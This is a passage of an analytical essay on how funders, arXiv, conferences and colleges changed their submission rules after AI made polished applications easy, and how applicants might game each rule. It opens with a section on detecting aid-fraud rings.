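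Comparing forms also produces false positives, because people in a prison or a homeless shelter may honestly share an address. Investigators can't ignore these places, though, since fraudsters use them too. The Justice Department's *Three Women Indicted for Alleged Scheme that Used Prison Inmates’ Identities* describes an earlier case involving nearly $1 million in loans and the identities of California prisoners. A shared address is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but it is much further from proof of fraud than hundreds of refunds to one unrelated person.

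The method can also be slow, since a pattern appears only after a ring has submitted many forms, by which time it may have some of the money. The inspector general's office reported the suspicious parent data in March 2025, and the department flagged those students for identity checks. When the office began analysing more data in June, it found that the activity had continued. Either the rings hadn't noticed the checks or reusing parents' data still got them money. Any ring that had stopped reusing parents would no longer have appeared in the analysis. The office now recommends checking people when they create an aid account, before they reach the form, and Lemon-Strauss has suggested that the department will do more at that stage.

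Data analysis didn't expose every defendant. According to court records, the Nebraska defendant's roommate went to the authorities after the defendant allegedly tried to recruit him.

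## What followed when institutions changed the rules for submitting

Institutions have responded to the surge in polished submissions by banning AI-generated text, capping how much each person can submit, judging things other than the text, having applicants review one another, and choosing winners by lottery. Most of them then measured how many submissions they received or how long decisions took, but very few checked whether applicants had found a way around the new rule.

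| Remedy | What institutions have measured | Evidence on gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on AI-written applications | Apparently nothing yet | None |
| Caps on submissions per person | Total submissions | None on evasion |
| Recorded talks by authors | Nothing yet | None |
| Applicants reviewing one another | Speed, workload and consistency | One funding trial saw little tactical marking, but a study of online contests found some |
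| Partial lotteries | Number and diversity of applicants | Indirect at best |

### Bans and disclosure

For applications due from 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) will not treat an application as the applicant's own idea if AI substantially developed any section of it. Applicants may use AI for "limited aspects" of an application, but the rule doesn't define "substantially". If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refuse to pay costs, end the grant and refer the case as possible research misconduct.

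Geraint Rees told a webinar in June 2026 that such bans "are not enforceable" because detectors flag so many honest people, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). The detector in the medical school study flagged 2.7 per cent of statements written before ChatGPT was released. At that rate, a round of 35,000 NIH applications would produce about 945 flags even if nobody had used AI. NIH says it will use the latest detection technology, which may be more accurate, but it doesn't seem to have published an error rate or the number of applications it has turned away.

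Applicants can get around the ban by reworking a chatbot's draft until it no longer looks AI-written. The ban then mainly affects careless users and people who obey it. Qian and colleagues' word-count method could show whether AI text became rarer in NIH proposals after September 2025, though the measured rate would also fall if applicants got better at disguising AI text.

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). Disclosure is no easier to check than a ban, and authors will disclose AI use only if doing so doesn't hurt them, so it matters how reviewers use the disclosures. The rules for one British funding call, UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), tell reviewers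 not to consider or even speculate about whether an applicant used AI.

A narrower ban is easier to enforce. In May 2026 arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. Examples include citations of papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Few careful authors would fail this test. Research integrity experts still doubted that arXiv could apply the test to so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

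*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers that contain such leftovers, either blank placeholders or notes saying that the results were not real. One note described all the values in a table as "simulated placeholder results". Shah cautions that the notes don't prove that the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone. An author can also evade the rule by deleting the note and leaving the invented numbers in place.

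### Caps on submissions

Along with its ban, NIH adopted a cap of six applications a year for each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. The agency had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it:

submissions removed = total, over everyone above the cap, of (number they would have sent − cap)

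Suppose that a funder has 1,000 applicants, most of whom apply once a year, and introduces a cap of six.

| Applicants | No cap | Cap of six | Cap of six, after the one-time applicants start sending two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 who send 1 each | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 90 who send 3 each | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| 10 who send 20 each | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,370 | 1,230 | 2,130 |

The cap removes a tenth of the applications. If AI then makes it easy for ordinary applicants to submit a second one, the total is 55 per cent higher than before the cap, without anyone breaking the rules. NIH expected its limit to affect relatively few investigators, and a year later it had a record number of applications to review.

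Caps are better at limiting how much one person can gain by sending many applications. If each application has an independent 10 per cent chance, someone who sends 40 is almost certain to win at least one grant, while someone who sends six has a 47 per cent chance. A funder that cares about fairness between applicants might think a cap worthwhile even if its reviewers are no less busy.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

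The cap clearly didn't bring total submissions down, but it may have slowed their growth a little. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent, while average growth over the previous two years was nearly 3 per cent a month. Submissions vary from month to month for many reasons, however, and one month of data is too little to show whether the cap had an effect.

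The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit, which gives people a reason to submit their better work. Avasthi objects that arXiv has based the pace of publication on how much time its volunteer moderators have, even though researchers with AI tools can now honestly produce results faster.

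Conferences usually count a paper towards every author's limit, so coauthors can't avoid the limit by taking turns submitting. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set a limit of five papers per author for 2027. The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and STOC's organisers thought it reasonable to expect between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. Submissions more than doubled, to 1,665 on STOC's public list, while those to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50 and 66 per cent. STOC might have received even more without the limit, but few theorists would have written more than five good papers by the deadline anyway.

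ICLR is the clearest example of how little a high cap on papers per author can do. For 2027 it set the cap at 20, a number that fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded the year before, according to ICLR. Submissions then rose from about 20,000 to 60,000, by STOC's count.

ICLR's second limit, aimed at newcomers, allows each author to submit only one paper on which no author is experienced enough to review for the conference in return. In 2026, about 20 per cent of submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer, and about 40 per cent of those came from people who had submitted several. The new limit would therefore have affected at most 8 per cent of that year's submissions. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has adopted a similar rule for 2027.

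A newcomer can escape this limit by adding an experienced researcher who did none of the work as a co-author. ICLR admits that its rule creates an incentive to offer such "gift authorships" and says it is watching for them. The 20-paper limit helps by stopping any one researcher from being added to hundreds of papers. But well-connected newcomers will find it easiest to recruit such a co-author, and their papers may not be the strongest.

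### Judging something other than the text

STOC also requires authors to explain their work in a 20- to 30-minute video talk, with the author giving it visible. STOC's video instructions allow authors to use AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject even a technically strong paper because the talk is poor.

Having to prepare a talk for every paper should discourage people from submitting work they barely understand. But nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question, so an author could have a chatbot write a clear explanation and then rehearse it. The author would learn some of the mathematics along the way, though perhaps not enough to answer questions. Caltech's video interviews are harder to prepare for because the chatbot asks applicants about their research. Watching all of STOC's talks once would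 take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. If reviewers watch a talk only when they are suspicious, only the people they suspect will get the extra scrutiny.

STOC won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the recorded talks work. The committee could test them by questioning a random sample of authors live and checking whether those with good recordings also give good answers. It would also need to check whether reviewers mark down nervous speakers and those using a second language.

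Rees and Wilsdon propose judging applicants instead by their track record, which RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* describes as something AI agents can't simulate. That is true of a major discovery but much less true of a publication count. Submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years, partly because AI makes papers easier to write, and a funder that counted papers would give researchers another reason to write more of them. Reading a few of an applicant's best papers closely would be harder to game, but funders are already short of the expert time this takes.

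Rees suggests judging a track record "as appropriate to a researcher's career stage", which could reduce established researchers' advantage. A new PhD wouldn't compete directly with a professor, but there would still be little evidence for judging someone who has published only one paper. Neither Rees nor Wilsdon offers a trial showing how much bias would remain.

Colleges can also use supervised exams, which don't depend on reputation and keep chatbots out, avoiding the main weakness of essays written at home. MIT restored its admissions test requirement in 2022, and Dartmouth did so in 2024. But MIT acted months before ChatGPT appeared, and both colleges argued mainly that scores helped them predict how students would do and find able applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds, so neither decision was a test of exams as a remedy for AI writing. Families can still pay for coaching, and students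 can retake the test and send their best score, which favors those who can afford several attempts.

In 2024, Duke kept its application essays but stopped giving them a numerical score, partly because it could no longer assume they showed a student's own writing ability. This removes the direct reward for a polished essay, but one may still impress the admissions officers who read it. A college that dropped essays entirely would end the gaming of essays, but it would also lose what honest students say about themselves, and applicants would shift their effort to grades, activities and recommendations.

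### Applicants who review one another

Under distributed peer review, people who apply for a grant also review other applications to the same call, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. This also makes it laborious to submit many applications. In the British call, each team has to review about eight rival proposals, so if someone could send 40 applications to such a call, they would have to write about 320 reviews. A team that doesn't deliver its reviews on time loses its own application.

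UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, tried using applicants as reviewers in a pilot run by the UK Metascience Unit. *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that decisions came about three months sooner, 53 to 65 per cent faster than in typical UKRI calls. Agreement improved from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging more opinions would by itself produce about the same improvement, so this is weak evidence about whether applicants make good reviewers.

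In July 2026 UKRI promised to use the method more widely as part of a plan to cut the median time for one kind of grant from 195 days to 90, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). Faster decisions are a benefit, but they don't show that the marks were honest.

When applicants review each other's proposals and the funder ranks them by average mark, a selfish reviewer does best by giving every rival the lowest possible mark, as *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) explains. Suppose 100 teams compete for ten grants, and each reviews eight proposals on a scale from 1 to 6. The team in eleventh place has about a 59 per cent chance of reviewing at least one of the ten proposals ahead of it. If that proposal deserves a 5 and the team gives it a 1, the proposal's average over eight reviews drops by half a point, which could easily decide who gets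 a grant when the leading proposals are close together.

UKRI's 2026 rules remove this incentive by dividing applications into two pools. Reviewers from one pool mark only proposals from the other, so their marks can't change the ranking of their own application. This works fully only if the funder decides in advance how many grants each pool will get. If the pools shared one budget, reviewers could still improve their own chances by marking down the other pool. The drawback of a fixed split is that one pool may happen to contain more of the best proposals. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, think the two-pool design works best when proposals are similar.

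Two pools don't prevent applicants from trading favours, so UKRI also avoids having any two reviewers mark each other's proposals. Moderators look for low marks without a clear justification, and a reviewer who gives them can have their own application rejected. But a chatbot could now supply a plausible justification for almost any mark. UKRI lets reviewers use AI only to improve their wording, and that rule is as hard to enforce as NIH's ban.

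The best comparison with an ordinary panel comes from Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, which had both applicants and a panel judge the same 140 proposals. The applicants chose 10 and the panel chose 11, but only three were on both lists, according to *Applicants as reviewers*. Random choices would have overlapped by about one. The applicants' choices were also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, on average only about half of the applicants' 10 winners would have kept their grants.

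Benson Marshall and colleagues report that tactical marking didn't seem to be widespread in this trial. The foundation helped to prevent it by leaving out the most extreme marks before averaging. This removes an isolated 1 but doesn't stop a reviewer from giving a rival a 3 instead of a 5. Such a mark would be hard to tell from a harsh but honest one, because differences between reviewers explained about 20 per cent of the variation in marks and differences between proposals only 9 per cent. Decisions took six weeks instead of 13 or 14. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* adds that each person spent about 60 per cent less time reviewing.

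Online design and innovation contests in which contestants rate one another provide better evidence of tactical marking. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) compares how the same people rated others when they were competing and when they weren't. Highly skilled contestants were up to 6 per cent more likely to give another skilled contestant zero stars when both were in the same contest. Past winners were more likely both to give these ratings and to receive them. Researchers might behave better than contestants because they care about their reputation, or worse because a grant can decide a career.

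The largest use of distributed peer review is at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, where applicants have reviewed most proposals for telescope time since 2021. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed more than 20,000 proposals and found that applicants and the earlier panels produced broadly similar rankings by region, gender and experience. Reviewers rated 10 per cent of the written reviews as low quality. The similar rankings don't rule out tactical marking, because a few reviewers could mark down particular rivals without changing the average for any group.

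ALMA's design makes it less rewarding for reviewers to mark down their rivals unfairly. Reviewers must rank ten proposals from best to worst, so they can't put every rival last. With about 1,600 proposals in a cycle, each reviewer can push down only a tiny share of the competition. In a small call with 100 applicants, eight unfair reviews matter far more, and it would be worth the trouble to split applicants into two pools that review each other's proposals.

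### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners from those. The British Academy has used one for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Around 60 per cent of applicants have passed the quality threshold in each round, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

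The draw weakens the incentive to polish. In the earlier example, faking up to 10 points was worthwhile for applicants. If passing gives only a one-in-three chance of winning, faking is worthwhile only up to about 3.3 points. Applicants safely above the threshold gain nothing from more polish.

AI undoes much of this by making faking easier. If faking takes a tenth of the effort, applicants can still fake 33 points, enough to get many weak proposals into the draw. The lottery also removes part of the reward for real improvement, because an outstanding proposal has the same chance as one that barely passed.

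The share of British Academy applicants who passed stayed at about 60 per cent as chatbots spread. This is slightly encouraging, since the share should have risen if polished writing alone was getting weak proposals through. But assessors may have become stricter as proposals improved, or judged them against one another.

Lotteries also increase the reward for applying often. Suppose a funder has 200 grants and receives 1,000 applications, 600 of which pass. Under a strict ranking, someone who sends three proposals that all rank around 400th wins nothing. In a lottery among the 600, each proposal has a one-in-three chance, so the applicant has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one grant. A funder could prevent this by allowing each person one entry. A cap works much better for this purpose than for limiting total volume, because it gives everyone who passes the same chance.

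A lottery can attract more applicants even if nobody applies twice, because people who would never have ranked near the top now have a chance. Applications to the British Academy scheme rose from about 600 in the last round before the lottery to more than 1,100 in the latest round. The lottery may have caused some of this increase, but ChatGPT appeared in the year the lottery began, and applications also rose at many funders that didn't use lotteries. The Academy extended the trial because applicants and winners had become more diverse, not because it had found less gaming.

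The UK Metascience Unit tested a milder version, the partial lottery, in which only proposals near the funding cutoff enter the draw. It concluded that there isn't enough evidence to call partial lotteries highly effective. A partial lottery keeps the full reward for an outstanding proposal, but it also leaves applicants more reason to polish, since they can still avoid the draw by scoring higher.

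A German foundation put a lottery before peer review. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) describes a study that found this could reduce costs and the work of applying, and raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter. If applicants write a full proposal only after winning the draw, the losers don't spend time on one. But the winners still compete on their proposals, so they have as much reason as before to write whatever reviewers like. If entering takes almost no work, the funder has to make sure that nobody enters more than once.

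### NIH's proposal to stop reporting scores

NIH is considering a change that would also make small differences between scores matter less. In August 2026 it proposed to report each application only as "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed". Panels would keep scoring as they do now, but neither applicants nor the staff who recommend awards would see the final score. Comments on the proposal were due by 13 October.

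NIH argues that scores are imperfect estimates and that staff should also consider health priorities, the workforce and the rest of its research. It doesn't mention gaming among its reasons. It had already stopped relying on fixed score cutoffs for funding in November 2025.

The change could still affect how applicants adapt. A small gain from better wording would no longer help an application well inside the top quarter, but it would still matter near the boundary. Applicants would learn less about how close they had come, although they would still receive the written critiques and the individual reviewers' scores. Within each category, NIH staff would choose according to the agency's published priorities. Applicants might respond by choosing projects that serve those priorities, or just by rewording the same project to match them.
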